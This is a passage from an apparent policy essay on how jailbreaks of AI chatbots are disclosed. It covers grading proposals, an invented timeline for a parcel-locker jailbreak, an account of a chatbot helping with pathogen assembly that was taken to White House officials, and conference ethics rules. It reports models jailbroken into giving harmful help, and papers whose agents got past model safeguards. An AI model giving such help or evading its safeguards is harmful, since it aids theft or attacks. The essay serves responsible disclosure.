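Anthropic lets graders raise a score if the formula understates the risk, but not lower it. It would be simpler to give one score for the current risk and another for the risk the day after the method leaks, and to use the second to set the deadline for a fix.

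CNAS proposes a similar scale, with the useful addition of whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task the AI carries out by itself. It would also have the government do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when the public should hear about it. This would remove the developer's temptation to grade itself leniently. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may sometimes want a useful jailbreak to keep working.

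### Proposals for something better

Barton-Cooper and Gleave first propose NDAs that would let companies keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allow a tester to describe the finding in general terms once it is fixed or a set period has passed. The tester could also warn governments and other affected companies at any time. This is the easiest of their proposals to support, because the main downside for companies is embarrassment and Anthropic already does much of it for cyber jailbreaks.

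They also want each company to publish the rubric it uses to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an expert to predict the grade. At present, one company may have little interest in a finding that another considers critical. An independent expert would hear appeals, and the company would publish how often it overruled the expert.

A detailed rubric is fairly safe in cybersecurity, but in biology a list of exactly which answers earn the highest grade would show an attacker which questions to ask. A company could avoid this by publishing the kinds of help that count, such as correcting a failed experiment, and showing the specific examples only to the expert who hears appeals.

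Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse. A tester would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the tester's identity, grade the jailbreak, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

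These figures would be valuable because the public currently can't tell a company that fixes jailbreaks in two days from one that ignores reports of them. A clearinghouse would also help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since the first company to receive one now has little reason to tell its competitors. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to one another, and the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged for its members to share information. But an outsider can't submit a jailbreak to the Forum and track what happens to it.

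The main risk is that thieves would target the clearinghouse, because it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model. Telling more people also makes leaks more likely. Google Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties for this reason, and adds that embargoes with many members have slowed fixes and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. An AI clearinghouse would have to decide, for instance, whether to trust a small start-up or a Chinese developer with a jailbreak that also works on American models.

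It could reduce these risks by sending each company only the examples that work on that company's model and deleting most of its own copies after the fix. It would also need some power over companies that ignore it. Publishing the number of unanswered reports is probably enough pressure for companies that care about their reputation, but it may not work on those that care least, which need the pressure most.

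An early version may already exist. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool but note that it depends on AI companies choosing to cooperate. Using an existing coordinator is a good idea because CERT/CC has decades of practice persuading reluctant companies. CERT/CC would still need specialists to judge whether a chatbot's advice about a virus is dangerous or nonsense.

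### A timeline for an invented jailbreak

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that makes the chatbot Tansy explain how to break into Pellbox lockers. It also works on Yarrow, another company's hosted chatbot, and on Bramble, an open-weight model. The tester stops after getting enough evidence to show that the jailbreak works and stores it securely. The tester hasn't signed an NDA.

| Day | What happens | What the public hears |
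|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester sends the method to all three developers, and tells Pellbox what the chatbots revealed about its lockers. | Nothing |
| 3 | Tansy's and Bramble's developers reply. Yarrow's don't, so the tester asks a coordinator to contact them. | Nothing |
| 7 | The coordinator registers the report. | "A tester has reported a jailbreak that affects several AI models. The developers have until day 30 to respond." |
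| 10 | Tansy's developers add a filter. The tester tries 20 variations, and six still work. | Nothing new |
| 21 | Tansy's developers improve the filter, and it stops all 20. | Nothing new, because Yarrow still has the flaw |
| 30 | The embargo ends. | "The jailbreak helped with theft. Tansy's developers fixed it in 21 days. Yarrow's have not fixed it. At least one open-weight model is also affected." |
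| 40 | Yarrow's developers fix it after a week of awkward questions from journalists. | "Yarrow's developers have now fixed it." |
| 90 | The tester publishes the results of the tests. | How many variations each filter stopped, and how many innocent requests it now blocks |

Thirty days is shorter than Project Zero's 90, but a hosted chatbot is quicker to fix than most software. Anthropic also aims to publish details of the most serious flaws it finds in other people's software after thirty days. If thieves are already using the jailbreak, the tester should allow about seven days, as Google does.

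Unlike Project Zero's notice, the day 7 notice leaves out the names. Naming a product early makes sense if other companies have to pass on the fix, but most users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install. Naming Tansy would mainly encourage people to attack it. The drawback is that customers can't tell which chatbot to avoid, and the developers feel less pressure until day 30.

The hardest decision in the table is whether to name Yarrow before it has a fix. Naming it is probably right for the parcel locker jailbreak, because a few extra thefts would do little damage and the developers have ignored everyone. If the jailbreak helped with biological weapons, the tester should give Yarrow's name to officials and tell the public only that one developer had failed to act.

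The tester never names Bramble publicly, since people who want to misuse it can keep an old copy. For the same reason, the tester never publishes the messages that make the jailbreak work, even after both hosted chatbots are safe. Researchers who need these messages can ask the coordinator.

If the tester had instead found the jailbreak through a bounty with the same terms as Anthropic's for biology, they might have been paid $35,000. But without the company's consent, they could tell the public only that the bounty exists and that they took part.

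## What do confidential briefings to officials achieve?

An AI developer can fix its own chatbot, but it can't make DNA companies check their customers or order a stockpile of vaccines. Someone who wants those measures has to persuade officials, who will want more proof than a public warning can safely contain. In a confidential briefing, a tester can name the pathogen and the model, explain the method and hand over complete transcripts. Officials then get all five levels of detail, while the public gets two or three, or none.

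Officials may also know things the tester doesn't. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) points out that AI companies lack classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. Governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users and their understanding of what the models can do. Neither side can publish what it has, so they can only share it in private.

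### The box at the White House

*How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026) dates the best-known briefing of this kind to spring 2023. Kevin Esvelt had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The New York Times reports that the chatbot gave accurate instructions and listed the raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks.

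The colleague was evidently Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him entering the White House grounds with a dozen test tubes in a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. According to Hersman and Nelson, Casagrande said the chatbot had also suggested targets and suitable weather.

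Casagrande's box, like the bag of sugar that William Cohen held up in 1997, made an abstract danger easy to picture. But Cohen was on television, where al-Qaeda could watch, while Casagrande was in a room full of officials. In a briefing, a tester can be vivid without creating much of an attention hazard.

The box was less impressive as evidence. It showed that a chatbot would give directions and that Esvelt could get the ingredients. But Esvelt could tell good advice from bad, and nobody assembled the pathogen, the step at which sceptics such as Gustavo Palacios think an amateur would fail. An official who saw the test tubes could easily have concluded that a beginner with a chatbot was most of the way to causing a pandemic.

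The public heard a more careful version in December 2023, when Casagrande gave a Senate forum a summary of what he said could be shared publicly. *Written Statement* (Casagrande, 2023) doesn't mention the box. It describes how his company, Gryphon Scientific, asked leading chatbots several dozen questions covering every stage of making a biological weapon, repeating each question at least ten times. The chatbots often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, which suggested that the next ones would do better. Casagrande says these tests couldn't show whether the knowledge was enough to help an attacker, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well.

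This is a good public warning because it describes the design of the test, the trend and the main weakness without revealing any of the questions. Senators who read it learned more about the limits of the evidence than anyone could have learned from the test tubes alone.

The statement also shows why anyone who briefs officials on early results needs to brief them again if the results change. Casagrande reported early results from what was apparently the RAND study. Teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. He called this finding preliminary because there were few teams, and the study later found no effect.

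Bloomberg published its account of the box on 2 August 2024, more than a year after the meeting. Later accounts added Esvelt's role and named ChatGPT. The unassembled pathogen was the virus that The New York Times later got ChatGPT to discuss, and the newspaper didn't print its name. If a standard jailbreak could still get ChatGPT to discuss that virus three years later, the briefing had not led to a lasting fix.

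### What policy followed

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that called for new standards for screening DNA orders and made compliance a condition of federal life science funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the standards in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Nobody seems to have shown publicly that the box caused the order, though Hersman and Nelson say that it sent security officials a powerful message. Dario Amodei was also briefing officials that year. Science|Business' *US launches new controls* traced the screening rules to years-old worries among scientists and think tanks, and mentioned the researchers who revealed in 2017 that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. The box may have helped get an already popular idea into an order that was already being written,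 which would still be a useful thing for a briefing to do.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order and asked for a revised screening policy by August 2025. A year after that deadline, the new version had yet to appear, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Preparing a briefing

A briefing can easily alarm everyone present without making any of them responsible for acting. The tester can reduce this risk by settling a few things beforehand.

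The meeting should include someone who can understand the evidence and someone who can act on it, and these are rarely the same person. For the parcel lockers, that might mean a burglary specialist from the police and an adviser to the minister who can order a recall. Briefing two offices also means the warning isn't lost if one official leaves. The meeting should include no more than a handful of people, since each could leak the details.

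The tester should ask how the agency wants to receive the sensitive material, and shouldn't email it. Showing the transcripts at the briefing and then taking them home is often enough. If officials need a copy, they should say where they will store it and who may open it.

Testers also need two documents. The first contains the method and the transcripts and stays locked up. The second records the meeting and leaves out anything a thief could use.

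| Entry | What the tester writes about the lockers |
|---|---|
| Present | "A burglary specialist and an adviser to the minister" |
| Evidence | "They read the full transcripts and watched us open a locker." |
| Doubts | "We haven't checked whether a search engine would work as well." |
| Request | "Order the manufacturer to replace the locks." |
| Answer | "The adviser will reply by 1 April." |
| Review | "On 1 June we will decide whether to tell the public, and how much." |

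The second document is harmless, so the tester can later show it to a journalist or a parliamentary committee to prove that officials knew. The last entry matters most because, without a date, officials can keep saying "not yet" for years, and the tester loses the pressure that a deadline gives Project Zero.

Some private discussions soon lead to a public document. On 29 November 2023, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a meeting on AI and biology for companies, officials and non-profits, who agreed not to attribute remarks. The center's *Key Takeaways and Action Items* (2023) then made the results of the meeting public. Advice written for a government can also be published. Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* describes a report the office wrote for President Biden, which later became public. Its recommendations included a safe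 harbour, which would help anyone with a jailbreak to report.

### What the law keeps confidential

The largest AI developers must now do some confidential reporting. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires them to publish reports on their most powerful models. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

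This partly solves the problem of unexplained gaps under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. But the redaction rule only requires the developer to keep the full text, not to send it to anyone, so an official would have to suspect something before asking to see it.

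Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff who need to know.

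As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that enforcement starts in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Unlike California's law, New York's doesn't protect employees who report dangers.

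The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission says are few. These companies send the Commission's AI Office reports on their models' risks, and may omit from any public summary details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential. The code's transparency chapter covers more ordinary documentation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the chapter recommends publishing this documentation but doesn't require it.

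| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU code, transparency chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential material | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | The same | Model documentation, when the AI Office asks |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt | Within 72 hours; also 24 hours for imminent danger | Not in this chapter |
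| How long companies keep the full text | Five years | Five years | At least ten years after release |
| What the public gets later | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | Whatever the company chooses to publish |

David Relman's finding would not necessarily have reached an official under either American law. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means that someone has been hurt after a model was stolen or control of it was lost, that a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot giving a tester an excellent plan for an attack does not meet that definition. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it could redact the worrying part.

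Both laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form without an AI model. This is the comparison 1a3orn asked for, and it is sensible. It also lets a developer say what Google said about Esvelt's chats, that the information was already available, and the developer is the first to judge whether that is true.

### Governments that do their own testing

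Officials who test a model themselves don't have to rely on anyone else's account of the results. The commitments AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 included "internal and external security testing", according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The UK's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI have since tested leading models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. The developers learn the details of any problems the testers find and can fix them.

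The two institutes publish some of their results. In May 2024 the British one reported on five models under colour codenames and said that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. The public learned that the danger was real but not which products to worry about. For the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, the public knows the model's name and how quickly the institute developed it, but not how the method works. This level of detail, the third rung, is about right for a hosted model.

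In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, including how much more easily a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's. Its opinion of Claude Fable 5's safeguards reached the public through Anthropic. This difference may be due to access, since DeepSeek's models are free to download and CAISI needs American developers to give it access to theirs. But a tester that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to be tactful about that company's products. Both institutes could publish a list of which models they have tested, when, and how many serious flaws the developer has still not fixed, and attackers would learn very little from it.

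Voluntary testing also misses a lot. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges CAISI to test specialised biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. An academic who puts one of these tools online may have no safety team for CAISI to brief.

### Why a warning may go nowhere

A confidential briefing is useful only if the officials who receive it understand it. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, three former officials told the Washington Post. After Trump returned, the team shrank, and at times nobody there worked only on the subject. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, who presumably couldn't hear the classified parts of a briefing. The White House also shut a National Security Council unit on health security and removed all the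 staff of its pandemic office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in 2026.

The New York Times reported that several top experts, including the council's leading scientist, left in 2025 and had not been replaced by April 2026. A White House official responded that the administration was committed to keeping Americans safe, and that some staff on the council and in several agencies focused on biodefence. In August an official told the Post that the administration was strengthening Biden's screening policy, which the official described as inadequate and technically limited despite the many people who had worked on it. The official didn't address the questions about staffing.

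The criticism of the old policy has some merit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticized the policy for relying on DNA companies' own word that they complied. Having thirty experts evidently doesn't guarantee a good policy. But the smaller team had missed its own deadline by a year, so it is hard to call the change an improvement. The former officials spoke anonymously and may overrate their old jobs, although three of the four had worked for both presidents.

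The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in leading on biosecurity that has lasted nearly 30 years and six administrations. A warning delivered during a boom may be shelved by the time anyone could act on it. Interest was growing again in 2026, and the Post reported a series of private briefings by OpenAI for the White House and half a dozen agencies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials had changed their minds about overseeing AI because new models turned out to be good at hacking.

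Officials may also want the dangerous ability for themselves. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco in July 2025 to discuss using its systems for biological defence, and it has since been trying to give officials a special version of GPT for that purpose. CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that when the chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive about Claude Mythos Preview, an official was already talking about evaluating technology the government might use. Defenders need good tools, but a meeting that is both a warning and a sales pitch is a poor place to decide whether a product should be on sale. An independent tester with nothing to sell can avoid this problem by going first to an agency whose only job is defence.

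If officials classify a warning, the people who could fix the problem may not have the clearance to read it. The American classification rules, issued in 2009, cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so someone who found a jailbreak at home can usually still talk about it after briefing officials. A tester working under a government contract may not be able to, and should ask before signing. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because American law can treat information about them as secret no matter who came up with it.

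Finally, secret evidence can be wrong, and the public can't tell. The American and British governments went to war in Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Officials could similarly use a secret finding about a chatbot to justify passing a bad law or failing to pass a good one. Disclosing when officials received a warning and what they were asked to do wouldn't help an attacker, and it would let voters at least judge how officials responded.

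### When officials do nothing

Officials sometimes have a good reason for waiting that they can't share, such as a police investigation. Governments are also slow, and passing a law takes longer than updating a chatbot's filter. A tester should therefore ask for a reason and allow months rather than weeks, unless someone is already using the method.

If officials neither act by the agreed date nor explain why, a public warning is justified when they had enough evidence, had the power to act, and might respond to pressure. The last condition matters because a warning that officials ignore can be worse than silence, as it was when Tansy's makers ignored the report about their filter.

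It helps to focus the warning on the officials' delay instead of the weakness itself. The Post's article reported that a screening policy was a year late, which readers can complain about to Congress but which is of very little use to a terrorist. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks legislators for a law making screening compulsory, because a bad actor could do outsized harm by ordering DNA. It describes the weak point in general terms, as people have done for two decades.

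For the lockers, the tester could write: "In March we showed the police and the ministry that chatbots can help people break into one brand of parcel locker. We asked them to have the locks replaced by June. They haven't done so and haven't told us why." This statement stays on the second rung. If the ministry still does nothing, the tester could name Pellbox, which would at least help its customers.

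Knowing the name of a dangerous virus wouldn't protect anybody in the same way, so the tester should keep it out of the public warning no matter how long officials delay. It is better to take the full evidence to others who can privately press the officials to act, such as the legislators who oversee the agency or a friendly government with more biologists.

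## How do conferences and journals handle papers with hazardous content?

Many of the people who test AI systems are academics, whose careers depend on publishing papers. Their findings usually go to conference or journal reviewers, who may notice a danger the authors overlooked. But reviewers also want evidence, and may ask for the details the authors chose to leave out.

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, where volunteers review papers on a fixed schedule. Suppose some academics find a jailbreak that gets the chatbot Tansy to explain how to break into Pellbox lockers, and submit a paper about it to NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences.

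### The locker paper at NeurIPS

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to fill in a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist. Answering "no" on the checklist usually isn't a reason for rejection, and the organisers ask reviewers to reward authors who are frank about possible harms. This is sensible, because authors who expected to be penalised for frankness would write vague answers.

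NeurIPS also has a code of ethics. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as conditions users must accept. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Every submission should include enough information for others to reproduce the results. The code also rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Its reading list includes the paper by Urbina and his co-authors on toxic molecules.

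NeurIPS's disclosure rule suits ordinary software better than jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that several AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure procedures, so researchers may have no procedure to follow. Other procedures are too strict. Anthropic's biology bounty, for example, lets people publish only with the company's consent, so obeying the rule could mean never publishing the paper. NeurIPS could avoid both problems by setting its own minimum, such as a private report followed by a fixed wait before publication.

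The paper then goes to reviewers, who must keep it confidential and can't paste it into an AI tool that NeurIPS hasn't approved. A reviewer or an area chair, who oversees the reviews, can flag it as a possible breach of the code. But they may miss the most hazardous details, because authors can submit up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material that reviewers don't have to read. The exact messages that make a jailbreak work are likely to be there or in an appendix, so a conference could publish working instructions that no reviewer has looked at.

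A reviewer might work for the company that makes Tansy. NeurIPS keeps reviewers away from papers by their own colleagues, but this doesn't by itself stop them from reviewing a paper about an attack on their employer's product. If the reviewer warns her employer, she breaks the confidentiality of peer review, but if she doesn't, the product's users stay exposed. The authors could have spared her this choice by telling the company before they submitted the paper. Lent and colleagues discuss a similar dilemma, taken from an earlier work on security ethics.

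A flagged paper gets a second set of reviews. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asks volunteers to nominate themselves and review up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July, but doesn't ask for experience in security or biology. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label the flagged papers, so attackers can't use labels to find hazardous ones.

Ethics reviewers can recommend changes but can't block a paper. The ordinary reviewers and chairs decide whether to accept it, although in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is. When this has happened, NeurIPS has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The locker paper would more likely be accepted with a request to remove the messages and say when Tansy's makers heard about the flaw. The authors can't upload a new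 version during the discussion, so the change would have to wait for the final version.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, along with the discussion between reviewers and authors. This is good for science, but it can reveal details that a paper redacted. If a reviewer asks why a jailbreak fails on another chatbot and the authors reply with an example that works, anyone can read the reply. The ethics review stays private unless the authors release it, so the public may see the hazardous exchange without the ethics reviewers' advice about it.

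### Softer rules at ICML and ACL

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code. ICML's *Research Ethics* tells authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected with their work and strongly encourages them to suggest ways to reduce those risks. Authors don't have to deal comprehensively with speculative risks from general-purpose methods.

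Most papers need an exception like this because nobody can foresee every use of a new training method. But the drug-design program that generated designs for nerve agents might well have qualified for the exception, since its makers had never considered that use.

ICML reviewers flag a paper under one of several headings, including bias, inappropriate applications such as weapons, and "privacy and security", where the example is about personal data. A jailbreak paper doesn't fit any of these headings well, so a hurried reviewer may conclude that it raises no ethical issue. ICML has no detailed rule of its own on disclosing flaws and refers authors to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion. ICML doesn't state whether its ethics reviewers can block a paper, but its *Peer-review Ethics* requires ordinary reviewers to tell the area chair about anything that might justify rejection.

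ICML also makes authors disclose funding from a company whose product they evaluate. The program chairs see this information, but the reviewers don't, because it could reveal who wrote the paper. Reviewers judging whether a test of Tansy was tough enough may therefore not know that Tansy's makers funded the test. The chairs can pass limited details to reviewers, and they probably should when a paper finds a chatbot safe.

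The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover software that handles human language, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. It uses a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one and expects authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), conferences from EMNLP 2025 onwards publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Readers can now compare what authors promised with what they did.

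At ACL, reviewers and editors flag papers, and ethics chairs decide which need a full ethics review. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) says that a huge majority of flags come without a reason. It asks reviewers to flag less, because unnecessary flags waste the ethics reviewers' time and can delay valuable research. It also asks them not to request a full review just because an author left out the optional ethics section or because a dataset on a sensitive topic might have a dual use.

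Advising reviewers not to flag a paper merely for having a dual use is understandable, since nearly all language software has one. But a reviewer who follows this advice may let through the rare paper whose dual use is a serious problem. A short list of things that always need a second look, such as a working jailbreak or an unfixed flaw, would catch most of those papers without bringing back the useless flags.

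### What security conferences demand

Computer security researchers have been publishing attacks for much longer, and their conferences have stricter rules. The Computing Research Association, an American body, drew on these rules when it advised other conferences on what to require. Its report, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024), suggests that authors who report a flaw should describe how they have told, or plan to tell, the people affected. If they aren't telling them, they should explain why and what else they are doing to limit the harm. The report adds that it is sometimes right to hold back results until somebody has dealt with the problem.

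Cranor and colleagues also recommend a separate ethics committee, smaller than the main one and with a wider range of expertise. They want conferences to publish the number of ethics reviews they carry out and the broad results. Readers could then see whether ethics review changes many papers or hardly any, and attackers would learn nothing from the totals.

Two leading security conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and USENIX Security, addressed hazardous content in their 2025 rules. IEEE S&P considered it ethical for authors to tell the affected company about a flaw 45 to 90 days before publication. They could submit the paper before telling the company, as long as the paper explained in detail what they had done or would do about the flaw. IEEE S&P allowed a longer wait only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the company gave convincing evidence that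 nobody else had known of the flaw and that the repair would take more time.

USENIX Security expected authors to report a flaw as soon as they discovered it. Authors who hadn't done so before submitting had to argue convincingly that the delay was better for the public, or risk rejection.

Suppose researchers discover the Tansy jailbreak on 1 January and publish their paper on 1 June. Under the USENIX rule, Tansy's makers should hear about it in January. Under the IEEE rule, the researchers could wait until 17 April. By then, several reviewers would have read about the jailbreak, while the only people able to fix it wouldn't know it existed. The USENIX rule is better for the public. Authors may dislike it because a quick fix can make their result look out of date, but reviewers can take that into account.

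By 2026, six security conferences had written ethics requirements into their calls for papers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares these requirements. In the table, "conditional" means a conference requires the item only in some cases or merely encourages it.

| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
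| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Can reject a paper for breaking the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

USENIX Security asks authors to list what they did to reduce each harm or, if they did nothing, the risks that remain. Admitting to having done nothing is uncomfortable, which is probably the rule's best feature. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, by contrast, give authors only a sentence or two of guidance, so they can reject a paper for failing to meet a standard they have barely described.

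USENIX Security doesn't treat approval from a university's ethics board as sufficient. The conference pointed out in its 2025 guidelines that these boards aren't expected to understand computer security. A board might reasonably approve the locker study because no volunteers took part, without considering what thieves could do with the results.

### What authors actually report

Two groups of researchers have checked how often authors do any of this. Both looked mostly at papers written before the newest rules.

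Lent and colleagues searched ACL's online archive for peer-reviewed papers on the security of language software, using terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out the words "attack" and "defense" to avoid skewing the sample. The search found 80 papers from 2019 to 2024. They read each one for any discussion of ethics, misuse or disclosure, and followed the links to check whether the code was there.

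In 41 of the 80 papers, the authors didn't discuss ethics. They mentioned possible misuse in 37%. None reported a coordinated disclosure. For 36% of the papers there was no usable code, because the link was missing or broken, or led to an empty folder.

The absence of any disclosure is less serious than it sounds, because many of the authors attacked old models such as BERT, which are still in use but outdated, and some attacked small models they had trained themselves. But those who experimented on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also didn't say whether they had told the companies. Disclosing a flaw before publication is possible. Lent and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Carlini and others, outside their sample, whose authors reported a flaw to OpenAI and published after the company had acted on it.

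Disclosure is also more work in this field than in ordinary software security. Reviewers like to see an attack tested on many models, and researchers have to write to each developer individually and perhaps correspond for weeks. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting developers 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For a paper that covers dozens of models, a coordinator such as CERT/CC would be more practical.

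Happe and Cito looked at a more dangerous kind of paper, in which researchers build AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves or with some human supervision. They found 35 such papers by searching a large publication index in June 2026, and another 19, mostly preprints (papers posted online without peer review), by following citations of two early papers. One of the two researchers then scored all 54 papers on eleven points. Two AI models also scored them, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

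Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged that their agent had a dual use, but only eight (15%) included a concrete step against misuse. Half of those eight qualified because they withheld their code, or restricted access to it, for security reasons. By contrast, 91% of the papers described safeguards for their own experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated network. Isolation keeps the agent from attacking the university's computers, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading the agent and using it to attack a hospital.

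The headline comparison of 57% with 15% depends on what counts as a step against misuse. If general advice to defenders, such as keeping software up to date, is included, the second figure rises to about a third. That advice may be adequate, because most of the agents use attacks that are already well known. Still, nearly half of the 31 papers that recognised the danger didn't include even general advice.

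In nine papers, the researchers got past a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none reported telling the developer. Happe and Cito think people in the field now see this as a normal part of the job. They trace the habit to the same two early papers, one of which they wrote.

Both audits measure what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. An author who emailed OpenAI but didn't mention it would count as having done nothing. Happe and Cito call this a gap in reporting and make no accusation. The gap still matters, because reviewers see only the paper, and students will copy what earlier papers included.

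Most of the 54 papers would have broken the 2026 rules, since only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the danger well. They would rather ask authors which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much harm they would accept. They also want authors to consider how better models could make the same agent more dangerous, which only two papers did.

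### Should authors release the code?

The two audits treat unreleased code in opposite ways. Lent and colleagues count the 36% of papers without usable code as a failure, because they think missing details slow defenders down more than attackers. Happe and Cito count withholding code for security reasons as a step against misuse, and warn that attackers could directly use the material released with half the papers they audited.

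Both can be right, for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave. Code that shows how to confuse an old language model is of little use to criminals and helps people who build filters. An agent that breaks into company networks is closer to a finished tool, and anybody can use it. A conference therefore shouldn't apply the same rule to both.

The usual rules favor release. NeurIPS asks for enough information to reproduce every result and strongly encourages authors to publish code and data. Researchers who describe an attack have an extra reason to comply, since a reviewer who can't run it may doubt that it works. Considering the danger more carefully doesn't seem to make authors withhold material, either. In Happe and Cito's sample, 70% of the 27 papers with released code or prompts mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of the rest.

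Conferences could resolve much of this conflict without new procedures. NeurIPS already lets authors submit code for reviewers, who must keep it confidential and may use it only for the review. It also accepts datasets with access restrictions if the paper describes the restrictions. Reviewers of the locker paper could test the jailbreak, while the published version could report the success rates and leave out the messages. The checklist could include "we withheld this because it is dangerous" as a standard answer, so that nobody worries about looking secretive.

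Authors who withhold the evidence should also claim less. If outsiders can't repeat the tests, it is fair to write "the jailbreak worked in 40 of our 50 attempts", but "Tansy is unsafe" goes further than readers can check. The same goes for a developer that keeps its tests private and announces that its model is safe.

Some journals have published papers without giving every reader the hazardous details. The journal that published the toxic-molecule paper let reviewers see details of the method that readers never got, and Science accepted controlled access to the disguised proteins in the Paraphrase Project. Journal editors have no fixed date to meet, so they can send a paper back several times or hold it while outsiders assess the danger, as they did with the H5N1 papers. A conference can't wait that long because its date is set, but it could let authors present the general finding and publish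 the full paper later.

### Papers that are already public

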